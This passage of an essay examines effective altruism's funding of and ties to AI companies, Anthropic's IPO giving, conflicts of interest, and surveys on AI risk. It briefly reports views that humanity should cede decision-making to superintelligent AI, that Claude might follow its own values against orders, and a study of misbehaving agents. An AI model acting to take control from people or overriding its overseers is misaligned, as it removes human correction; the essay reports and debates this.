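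There is no good evidence that Horizon's fellows or RAND's researchers took orders from Open Philanthropy. The arrangement still creates a conflict of interest, because a fellow's next job may depend on the same donor. Declaring that conflict whenever a fellow works on AI legislation would take almost no effort.

Opponents had the most reason to complain in 2022 and 2023, when effective altruists had unusual access and few rivals. Effective altruists have since lost too often to have captured AI policy. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Trump revoked the executive order that RAND helped to draft, and the movement's opponents have raised more election money than its allies.

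The record therefore looks mostly like ordinary advocacy by an unusually concentrated group of donors, with Public First's hidden spending as the clearest exception. Congress could reduce its dependence on those donors by hiring more technical advisers. It had an Office of Technology Assessment until 1995, when it stopped funding the office.

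## The charge that the movement is too close to AI companies

Some critics think effective altruism is too close to AI companies to hold them back, though Trump's officials accuse effective altruists of trying to do so. Open Philanthropy was an early funder of OpenAI, donors close to the movement were among the first investors in Anthropic, and people with ties to the movement work at both companies. In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public, which could make its founders and staff the largest donors to the charities that monitor the AI industry.

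### The grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended giving OpenAI $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI was then a non-profit, and Open Philanthropy received no shares in return. Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other member took charge of overseeing safety and governance. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) explains that the partnership mattered more than the money. OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed the larger arrangement in response. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to press for work on alignment and future policy problems.

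Open Philanthropy reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, the organisations building it would have far more influence than those that only studied its risks. It also thought that a funder close to one of these organisations could help make safety research respectable and create jobs for people who wanted to do it. It considered OpenAI and DeepMind the best fit, based largely on the views of its technical advisers. Two of those advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties on the page announcing the grant, though this didn't make the advice more independent.

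Critics objected at once. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) wrote that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that OpenAI was mainly getting an endorsement, since it didn't need the money.

Open Philanthropy was right that OpenAI would become extremely important, but what the board seat achieved is much less clear. Open Philanthropy planned to ask whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities", but no published evaluation appears to address this. During Karnofsky's time on the board, OpenAI set up a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft. He left in 2021, after the Amodeis had started a rival company.

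### The removal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, its chief executive, for not being "consistently candid" with it. Two of the four directors behind the decision had ties to effective altruism. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and was then at CSET, the Georgetown centre that Open Philanthropy funded. Tasha McCauley had served on the board of Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity that included the Centre for Effective Altruism. The other two, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora, were not known as effective altruists.

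Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. Toner and McCauley lost their board seats. Some commentators blamed the movement. Lovely, a journalist who examined its connection with the board, discussed the accusation that effective altruists show a "strange detachment from practical expertise".

The evidence that effective altruism caused Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI is weak. Ilya Sutskever had gathered much of the case against Altman himself. A law firm that reviewed the episode for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that the directors had lost trust in Altman, and that worries about safety or the pace of development had not driven their decision. OpenAI's new board had hired the firm, but Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, also said afterwards that he had withheld information from them. Some evidence does support the suspicion.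 Reuters reported that the board had approached Dario Amodei about replacing Altman and merging OpenAI with Anthropic, but he declined.

Whatever their motives, the directors had the legal power to remove Altman but couldn't make his removal last. Microsoft had offered the staff jobs, and many employees stood to make a lot of money if OpenAI continued as before. A board seat is worth much less to a safety-minded funder if employees and investors can overrule the board by threatening to leave.

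### Anthropic and its denials

The Amodeis left OpenAI with several colleagues and started Anthropic in 2021. Jaan Tallinn led its first funding round of $124 million, according to Huxiu's *了不起的盖茨比* (2026), a hostile Chinese account of the company's origins. Dustin Moskovitz also invested early. FTX put in about $500 million in 2022, and its bankruptcy estate later sold the stake.

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, is married to Karnofsky, who also works there. Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps write the principles that guide Anthropic's model Claude, was once married to William MacAskill. Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he led a team studying how soon powerful AI might come and how dangerous it might be. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he would help design Claude's character.

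The ties go beyond these friendships and marriages. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Dario Amodei, Askell and the co-founder Jack Clark have all taken the Giving What We Can pledge. Ben Mann, another co-founder, wrote a 2019 post called "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist". Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. But Anthropic had 5,300 employees by November, so even allowing for a smaller workforce at the time of the conference, very few of them registered.

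The Amodeis reject the effective altruist label. In 2023 Dario said he didn't consider himself an effective altruist, though he was "very sympathetic to a lot of it". Daniela told *Wired* in 2025 that she was "not the expert on effective altruism" and thought the term a bit outdated. Curi and Caputo report that Askell has said effective altruism is "not a theme of the organization".

Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, doesn't believe them. He cites a *New York Times* investigation that traced Dario's involvement back to 2008. He also cites Dario's 2010 guest post on GiveWell's blog about whether to give $10,000 to a charity that prevented tuberculosis in adults or one that vaccinated African children. Dario first leaned towards the tuberculosis charity because he thought an adult's death was two or three times as bad as an infant's, though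 he later changed his mind. Daniela and Karnofsky's wedding website said in 2017 that both were "excited about effective altruism".

This is strong evidence that the Amodeis were once part of the movement. They may still be telling the truth about how they see themselves now, since people often leave movements they joined when young. But Daniela's remark makes her sound much more distant from effective altruism than her past suggests. For anyone worried about conflicts of interest, whom the founders trust and where they give their money matter more than what they call themselves.

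### How much money could reach the movement

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising a record $81.3 billion, as Canelakes reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026). The table shows what its charitable promises were worth at that price. The staff figure is based on a *TechCrunch* estimate that assumed a price of $95, scaled down to $83.

| Source of money | Value at $83 a share | Who decides where it goes |
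|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | About $70bn | Anthropic |
| Shares pledged by staff, with the company's match | About $66bn | The employees |
| Founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $112bn | The seven founders |

All of these figures will change with the share price. Fortune reported that by 4 December the price was about 45% above the offer price, which would make the three worth about $360 billion together.

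Little of this money can be donated yet, because most employees have to wait up to 180 days to sell or give away their shares, and the founders up to a year for most of theirs. Many employees will give through donor-advised funds, which let donors take a tax deduction immediately and choose a charity later, with no deadline for paying the money out. The founders could also change their minds, since their pledges are, in the words of Anthropic's filing with the regulator, "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) quotes Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, as saying that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

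Nobody has published a sound estimate of how much of the staff's and founders' money will reach causes that effective altruists favour. A tenth of it would be about $18 billion at the offer price, more than twice what Coefficient Giving has directed since 2014. Spread over ten years, that would be $1.8 billion a year, close to what Coefficient plans to spend in 2026 on AI safety and GiveWell's recommendations combined. If the founders gave nothing to these causes, a tenth of the staff's money would still provide about $660 million a year.

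The staff's share could be higher than a tenth because Anthropic matches each share that long-serving employees pledge with three more. Those employees joined when the company was small and probably had closer ties to the movement. But Anthropic's early gifts have also gone to San Francisco food banks and research on jobs, and at least one founder plans to donate to Trump's savings accounts for children. The head of Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on the welfare of wild animals, told Pollard that he expects "quite a bit" of new support for animal advocacy.

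Anthropic's founders would lose little of their power over the company by giving away their shares. Sataua (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that together they control 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. Each founder keeps a say in how to use those votes as long as he or she keeps 2% of the shares held at the time of the sale. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, limits the founders' control because it can appoint most of the board.

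### Can a movement oppose the companies that pay for it?

*Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and that humanists should take the lead instead. Dependence on donors with AI wealth could affect a charity even if none of them interfered. Suppose a charity gets 60% of its income from people whose wealth is in Anthropic shares and who give in proportion to that wealth. If it campaigned successfully for a law that halved the share price, it would lose 30% of its income. Its director might still support the law, but would have to be prepared to lay off much of the staff.

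Donors can also favour groups whose work suits them. Transformer quotes an EA Forum commenter who expects AI employees to be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". A company that wants to sell safe AI has little reason to object to charities that test models or study alignment, but groups that want to halt AI development threaten its business. Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her "because they serve Anthropic's interests".

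The refusal alone doesn't establish Coefficient's motive. Coefficient may simply think protests won't work, and under its old name it supported MIRI, which also wants a halt. But Elmore's group can't easily find out, because it has few other large funders to approach. If the field had more independent donors, the accusation would be easier to test and, if true, less damaging.

The new money might provide such donors. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its giving scheme, and more than 2,000 people are likely to make more varied choices than one couple. Coefficient has asked other funders to "correct our blind spots and make new bets". Yet according to *Incoming money integrity and collective action problems*, a post on the EA Forum, most Anthropic employees would rather rely on a fund manager they trust than assess individual charities. Using fund managers saves hundreds of charities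 from chasing the same donors, but if the employees choose the same few managers, most of the variety will disappear.

Torres expects the sale of shares to send "billions and billions of dollars" to a movement that Torres considers a dangerous cult. Torres cites the movement's conduct when it last had a lot of money, including the purchase of an $18.5 million country house in Oxfordshire, which most members learned about only after Torres publicised it. The purchase is a fair reason to demand published accounts from organisations that receive Anthropic money, but it doesn't show that the movement would spend most of a windfall badly, since GiveWell could also spend a large gift on bednets and vaccines.

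### Does effective altruism mainly fund itself?

Jacob Davis argues in Jacobin that the movement spends too much on its own members. He calculates that in 2025 Coefficient gave nearly $490 million of its roughly $840 million in grants to long-term and existential risks, mostly AI safety, and only about $150 million to global health and development. In his view, the conferences, think tanks and fellowships this money supports have become "a playground and safety net" for a privileged few.

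Davis is right that the two kinds of giving differ, since a family in Malawi can use a bednet without knowing anyone in the movement, whereas an AI safety grant usually pays a researcher who shares the funder's worldview. But a cancer charity also pays cancer researchers, and that doesn't mean it exists for their benefit. The research should be judged by whether it helps anyone else, which is much harder to check for AI safety than for bednets. Davis's figures also predate Coefficient's large increase in giving to GiveWell's recommendations, so his account of where the money is going looks out of date.

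He also argues that AI safety fails the movement's own test for choosing causes. He considers the problem intractable because researchers have no reliable plan for making advanced AI safe. He adds that it is among the least economically neglected problems in history, citing Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation.

That last step is mistaken, because building AI is not the same as making it safe. Anthropic raised about 45 times as much in one share sale as the donors on Manifund's list expect to give to AI safety in all of 2026, but most of an AI company's money goes to making its products more capable. If anything, the gap suggests that safety is still neglected. Davis argues more convincingly that some safety research also improves the products. Christiano and Dario Amodei helped develop a way of training AI on people's judgements of its behaviour, partly as safety research. OpenAI later used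 the technique to make ChatGPT helpful enough for a mass audience, which sped up the race.

### Do effective altruists want to hand power to AI?

Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety has received money from Open Philanthropy, makes a different accusation in *Suicidal Compassion*, an essay in the magazine that published Williams. He warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it.

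An example shows why this worries people. A utilitarian might think a universe of happy machines would contain 1,000 times as much well-being as the best future run by humans. A gamble with a 1% chance of producing that universe and a 99% chance of destroying everything would then be worth ten times as much as a guarantee of the best human future. To accept the gamble, the utilitarian would have to believe that machines can be happy, that their happiness counts as much as ours, and that it is acceptable to risk everyone's life without asking them.

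Effective altruism doesn't require any of these beliefs, and its members disagree on whether the far future matters most. Survey respondents who expected most of the future's value to lie in digital minds gave AI risks a higher priority, so they weren't indifferent to the danger. But the survey had no question about whether they would object if benevolent machines replaced people, which is what Hendrycks fears. Even a few people who wouldn't object could matter if they held senior positions in an AI company.

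On 25 November 2026, Axios reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Dario Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will. He said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and that letting it govern society is different from letting it drive a car. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight, and Axios stood by its report.

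The report supports part of the accusation, but it doesn't show how many employees hold this view or whether they are effective altruists. Some may have been predicting this outcome rather than endorsing it. RobertM of Lightcone, for example, expects people to stop steering the future once AI far surpasses them, and a person can expect that and still dread it. Letting a trusted AI manage an electricity grid is very different from letting AI replace humanity, although a society could move gradually from the first towards the second.

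Anthropic's most immediate decision of this kind is how far Claude should follow its own values when they conflict with an order. Askell and Carlsmith both work on this, so people with ties to the movement influence how much authority a widely used AI has. If Claude refused to help with a coup, it would be exercising some power over people, though most of them would probably approve.

### The case for working inside the companies

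People who defend working at AI companies usually assume that someone will build powerful AI whatever they do. If so, it would be better for at least one leading company to take the dangers seriously. Researchers there can study the strongest models months before anyone else sees them, and a leading company can show its rivals that a safety measure is affordable. Governments are also more likely to adopt a rule if a successful company already follows it.

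The argument depends on how much a careful company speeds up the race. Suppose a careful company has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if it reaches superhuman AI first, and its careless rivals have a 10% chance. If the careful company has a one-in-four chance of winning, the overall risk is:

(0.25 × 5%) + (0.75 × 10%) = 8.75%

That is better than the 10% risk without it. But if the extra competition makes everyone hurry and raises each company's risk by a fifth, the total becomes:

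(0.25 × 6%) + (0.75 × 12%) = 10.5%

In that case, the careful company has made the world more dangerous, even though it is twice as safe as its rivals. Nobody knows the real numbers, and Anthropic's employees have a financial reason to favour the first calculation.

Anthropic has had some influence on standards. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stronger safeguards to more capable models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within a year. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Department of War use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the department declared the company a supply-chain risk. People who fear an AI-enabled coup should welcome that refusal, because it shows that a company can put limits on military customers even when it loses business by doing so.

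The same policy also shows how competition weakens promises. Anthropic originally promised not to train more capable models unless it could ensure adequate safeguards, but it dropped that commitment in February 2026, in a revision that Karnofsky led. According to Transformer, he argued for helping companies adopt more safety measures that wouldn't delay their work. That makes sense if one company's pause would only let careless rivals catch up. But a company that adopts only the measures that don't slow it down will lack the ones people need most when a model turns out to be dangerous.

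OpenAI's record is worse. In 2023 it set up a team to work on aligning superhuman AI and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI disbanded the team within a year, after both of the team's leaders had resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and then joined Anthropic. Insiders had known more about the problem than outsiders, but they lacked the power to fix it.

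### Have effective altruists stood up to Anthropic?

Effective altruists have criticised Anthropic and supported rules it dislikes, which is evidence against Williams's claim that the movement can't oppose the industry. The Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the California bill SB 1047, which Anthropic wanted to weaken. Anthropic objected to letting the state penalise developers before any harm had occurred. Wiener made several of the changes Anthropic requested, and the company then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

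The halt MIRI wants would stop Anthropic as well as its rivals. METR, which many people associate with the movement, included Anthropic's internal models in its May 2026 study of misbehaving agents. Employees of AI companies also signed July's open letter calling for a slower pace.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned in a public post that the leading companies were gambling with humanity's survival. He left two months before his shares were due to vest, and the post reached more than 100 million people within a day. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) says Coxon had worried about AI long before he joined the industry and had the support of an effective altruist network. Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build AGI, intends this as an attack on the movement. But if he is right, it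 is evidence against Williams's claim, because effective altruists helped someone denounce the company they supposedly depend on.

Most of these episodes happened before Anthropic's employees could give away large sums, so they show that the movement has been independent but can't show that it will stay that way. Resignations like Coxon's may also leave a company with fewer people willing to object. Anthropic also funds some of the movement's political allies. By November 2026 it had given Public First Action $40 million that year, twice the $20 million it had announced earlier. That group is unlikely to campaign for a law that Anthropic strongly opposes.

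### Guarding against conflicts of interest

METR has one of the clearest funding rules. It told Transformer that it doesn't take money from AI companies, their executives or "people we work directly with on major risk management decisions", and that it is usually stricter in practice. Transformer's publisher, the Tarbell Center, also refuses money from leading AI companies and their current employees. But Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, so the policy doesn't make Transformer independent of the movement it reports on.

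Other groups have looser rules. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. In March 2026 the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI had no published policies on gifts from those companies' employees, so outsiders couldn't know whether these charities would refuse such gifts or disclose them.

A ban on direct gifts can also miss money that arrives indirectly. An Anthropic employee might give $5 million to a fund, whose manager then makes a grant to a charity that assesses Anthropic's models. The charity could truthfully say it had taken nothing from the employee. Donor-advised funds make such money harder to trace because they can pass on gifts without naming the donor.

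Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their Anthropic shares to a non-profit in 2025, so that they wouldn't profit personally. Their spokesperson told the *New York Times* about the transfer but didn't name the non-profit, according to Pollard. The transfer removes their personal financial motive for protecting Anthropic, but a higher share price could still mean more money for the causes they support. Selling the shares and spreading the money across other investments would solve more of the problem.

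Anthropic's policy requires its outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. This excludes shareholders, but may not exclude reviewers who hope for large donations from Anthropic employees. Karnofsky has acknowledged that many employees are "socially integrated into the AI safety community" and could become major donors to potential reviewers.

Published rules can't do much about friendships, marriages and shared beliefs. A reviewer who once lived with a company's founders may be honest and still give them the benefit of the doubt. Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford who has criticised the movement, thinks individual companies will struggle to resist competitive pressure without some way of holding the whole industry accountable. Governments could, for example, charge every large AI company a fee and use the money to pay inspectors, so that companies couldn't choose their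 inspectors or stop paying them after a bad report.

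## Would concern about AI risk exist without effective altruism?

Critics of effective altruism's money and its ties to AI companies sometimes also treat the movement as the source of concern about AI risk. If they are right, most warnings about AI trace back to a few donors, and any reason to distrust those donors is also a reason to discount the warnings. Otherwise, someone could think the movement arrogant and badly run and still want governments to act on AI. The question already matters in Washington, where, according to Forlini, Trump and other opponents of regulation attack effective altruism to discredit the wider anxiety about AI "before it hardens into legislation".

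Where a belief comes from doesn't settle whether it is true. But agreement among researchers who share donors is weaker evidence than it looks, because their views may not be independent. It is more useful to look at people who reached the same worry by another route.

### Warnings older than the movement

In a 1951 lecture, the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, wrote in 1960 that if people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. AI safety researchers now call this the problem of misalignment.

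In 1965, Irving John Good, who had worked alongside Turing, explained how machines might overtake people so quickly. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) recounts that Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpassed anyone at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, and "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". Good added that this machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

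None of these men owed anything to effective altruism, and neither did the first organisation devoted to the problem, which Yudkowsky founded nine years before Giving What We Can existed. But the early warnings also show that an idea may achieve little without money and staff. Thirty-five years passed between Good's paper and Yudkowsky's institute, and a recognisable profession took longer still to form. The idea's long history doesn't make it right, and Salvaggio, who has read Good, still calls self-improving AI a "speculative concept".

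### Scientists who changed their minds

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, but the progress of language models changed his mind. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, reconsidered his views after ChatGPT came out. Both had spent decades building the technology and had little to gain from calling it dangerous.

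Bengio is a less clear-cut example, because Open Philanthropy gave his institute in Montreal $2.4 million for safety research in 2017. But more than five years passed before he changed his mind about the risks. He now chairs the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on over 100 independent experts, including nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. The experts who wrote it had full control over its contents. The report is much more cautious than Yudkowsky's writing, describing some risks as already causing harm and others as uncertain but potentially severe.

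Independent experts disagree about the risk, however. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is effectively zero, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). That survey also found that many AI experts had limited exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. They might worry more if they knew the arguments, or the arguments may mostly reach people who already find them plausible.

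### What AI researchers say in surveys

Surveys can show whether concern extends beyond a few famous people. The two largest have results that seem to contradict each other. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) asked researchers how likely a catastrophe was. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) asked researchers to describe, in their own words, the one thing that worried them most.

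| | Grace and colleagues | O’Donovan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date of survey | October 2023 | June–July 2024 |
| Researchers invited | About 20,000 | 99,516 |
| Responses analysed | 2,778 | 4,260 |
| Response rate | 15% | 4% |
| Payment | About $50 | None |
| Result on catastrophe | Median estimate of 5% or 10%, depending on wording | 3% named existential risk as their main worry |

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. Their analysis includes only about 4% of the people they invited.

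The results are compatible, because a researcher can see a 5% chance of human extinction and still worry more about criminals using AI, which is more likely and more immediate. Malicious use was the most common concern in the open answers, at 11%, followed by careless or inappropriate use at 10%, misinformation at 9% and jobs at 7%. Another 4% named alignment and control, which overlaps with existential risk. Only 9% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in a separate survey. So a typical AI researcher in 2024 was optimistic about AI but didn't rule out disaster.

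With response rates this low, the people who answered might be unusually worried. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how large the effect of self-selection can be. People who chose to attend a Harvard event on AI risk gave a median of about 50% when asked much the same question as Grace's respondents.

AI Impacts' *FAQ*, by the leader of the Grace survey, describes several precautions against this. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95% of people who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This is the most convincing reply, because people who have barely considered the subject are unlikely to have responded out of alarm.

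Half of the respondents, about 1,400 people, put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or more. About 10% of all respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of such machines, which AI Impacts treats as a rough upper limit on the share who belong to the AI safety community. If all of them were in the worried half, removing them would still leave about 1,100 worried researchers who had published at leading venues. That number would stand even if everyone who ignored the invitation thought the risk was zero.

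The exact figure of 5% deserves less trust. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, declined to take part because he thought many questions assumed an "AI-doomer" perspective. For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines would eventually outperform people at every task. Asking about a catastrophe may also make it seem more plausible.

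Small changes in the wording of Grace's survey made little difference, but a change of format can greatly affect the answers. AI Impacts discusses a separate study in which people gave extinction probabilities almost a million times lower when the researchers showed them examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts replies that this has happened only once, and that someone who meant a minute chance could have answered 0% or 1%. Those points are fair, but they don't explain why the two formats gave such different answers. Many people probably have no settled number in mind. The survey is good evidence that ordinary AI researchers don't dismiss the danger, but their estimates are a poor guide to how big it is.

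Opinion may also have changed since 2024. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that over half of the researchers in a new survey want to slow or stop developing the most advanced AI. This can't be compared directly with the 9% from 2024, because wanting to slow AI down is different from thinking its risks outweigh its benefits.

### Company heads and the public

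In September 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay calling on America's top AI companies to cooperate in slowing down. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed it. At first sight this strongly supports the warnings, because all three run companies that profit from faster progress.

The AI leaders calling for a slowdown are less independent of effective altruism than they look. Amodei was once part of the movement, and Musk and Altman both praised Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. They could also have other motives. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* blames the AI industry for imposing the story that AI could destroy humanity. China has called the proposed slowdown a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. Calling for a slowdown also carries little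 risk for a company if nobody expects one to happen. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks a deal to slow down could be harder to negotiate than the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War.

Ball's account can't explain the concerns of Turing or Good, who had no AI products to sell. It also fits poorly with Hinton, who left the industry before giving his warnings. It may explain some of the publicity that company leaders get, but that doesn't explain why the worry exists.

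Many ordinary Americans now share the concern about AI risk. In a September Politico poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk of advanced AI destroying humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called this "almost certain", 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Public First, a London polling company separate from the American super PAC of the same name, surveyed 2,064 adults online, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. About half of respondents thought AI leaders sincerely believed their own warnings, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

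The 63% figure includes people who answered "moderate", and the timing of the poll probably raised it. The poll ran from 13 to 15 September, just after Jacob Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain reports that 27% of registered voters in late May and early June thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6% ranked AI among their top two issues. The questions differed, so it is unclear how much of the gap between 27% and 63% reflects a change of mind.

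Forlini suggests that hostility to AI has grown since the administration began attacking effective altruists, and cites the Politico poll. But that poll was taken just as the attacks began, so it can't measure their effect. Later polls at least show that concern persisted. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that in October, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten thought it very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

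Polls show that public concern about AI risk no longer depends on the effective altruism movement. They are not evidence of whether AI will destroy humanity, since most respondents know about the risk only from what others tell them. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own, which is the movement's traditional concern.

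### What the movement's money changed

The case for dependence is much stronger for the institutions that study the risk and draw attention to it. Open Philanthropy has funded AI Impacts, and in 2022 the survey's leader tried sending invitations with the logos of MIRI and Bostrom's institute. Response rates hardly changed, which suggests that the logos didn't attract a particular kind of respondent. AI Impacts also says that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so it has little reason to please any one funder. This is a better defense against the charge that funders buy results than against the charge that they influence which questions get asked, since a donor worried about bias in AI systems might have paid for a large survey on that subject.

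Earlier surveys came from the same circles. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes one that Bostrom ran with the philosopher Vincent Müller around 2013. They tried to reach sceptics, including people who had attended a conference where Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, gave a main lecture. Campaigners often back newer polls too. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Future of Life Institute supported a survey in which most national security experts rated the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership.

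The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, also publishes its own polls. In *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), it reported that three-quarters of American adults wanted strong rules on AI. In a separate Quinnipiac poll a year later, 86% of respondents supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI down, so the group doesn't seem to have invented the demand.

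Open letters provide both kinds of evidence. The 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war" came from a charity with Open Philanthropy funding. The charity could choose the wording and timing, but it couldn't make Hinton and Bengio agree. The same applies to *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), which groups linked to the movement helped organise. Its signatories, who include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Thinking Machines, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research, a more modest request than an immediate slowdown.

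Concern about AI risk would almost certainly exist without effective altruism, but fewer people would have worked on the risk before 2023. Politicians worried about ChatGPT would have found fewer bills and experts ready. Some of the risk might also be different, because the movement helped OpenAI and Anthropic in their early years. Without METR, which grew out of the same community, the public might not know the scale of the attack on Hugging Face.

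### AI safety without effective altruism

The AI safety field is now moving away from effective altruism, the movement that built it. The field includes newcomers who never joined the movement and older members who have stopped calling themselves effective altruists and say only that they work on AI safety. Local and university groups have also changed their names. Olvera adds that many people who work on computer chips, cybersecurity or export controls would rather avoid even the "AI safety" label.

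Adopting a new label doesn't make a researcher's views independent of effective altruism. A researcher who has never read Peter Singer may still have taken a BlueDot course, trained at MATS and joined a laboratory that Coefficient Giving funds. That history matters more than whether the researcher identifies as an effective altruist when judging how much weight to give many similar warnings. A government scientist who found the same problem with public money would add stronger evidence.

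One member argued in a 2025 essay that the separation endangers the movement's soul. The member accepted that people building broad alliances needn't advertise a niche philosophy, but worried that they would forget why they wanted influence. An organisation might take up popular, low-stakes subjects to win allies, planning to return to extinction risk once it has power, and then never return. A reader described three ways this could happen. Leaders might keep waiting for a little more influence, new staff might gradually change an organisation's values, or people might start seeking approval from Washington instead of from their old friends.

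As a remedy, the essay's author suggests that people who think an AI project is the best use of their time should occasionally look hard at factory farming or at children dying of malaria, and explain why the project matters more. The author also recalls meeting several graduates of BlueDot's course who seemed unaware that AI might pose an existential risk. These are anecdotes, and the author admits to fictionalising another, about a retreat where hardly anyone was vegetarian. But the mechanism is believable, because charities in every field drift towards what their supporters reward.

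The opposing view is that a field this broad shouldn't depend on one philosophy. Conservatives worried about national security and trade unionists worried about work can both want people to stay in control of AI, without agreeing on what we owe to future generations or animals. If joining the field meant accepting effective altruism, many of them would stay away. The field would also suffer whenever the movement did, as when FTX collapsed. People with other starting points may notice dangers that effective altruists overlook, and agreement among people with different views would carry more weight than agreement among effective altruists alone.

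For most of the field's work, the second view is more persuasive. An engineer can find a flaw in a model's safeguards without having an opinion about malaria bednets. The essay's argument applies better to funders. Engineering skill doesn't help Coefficient Giving decide whether its next $10 million should go to AI safety or malaria.
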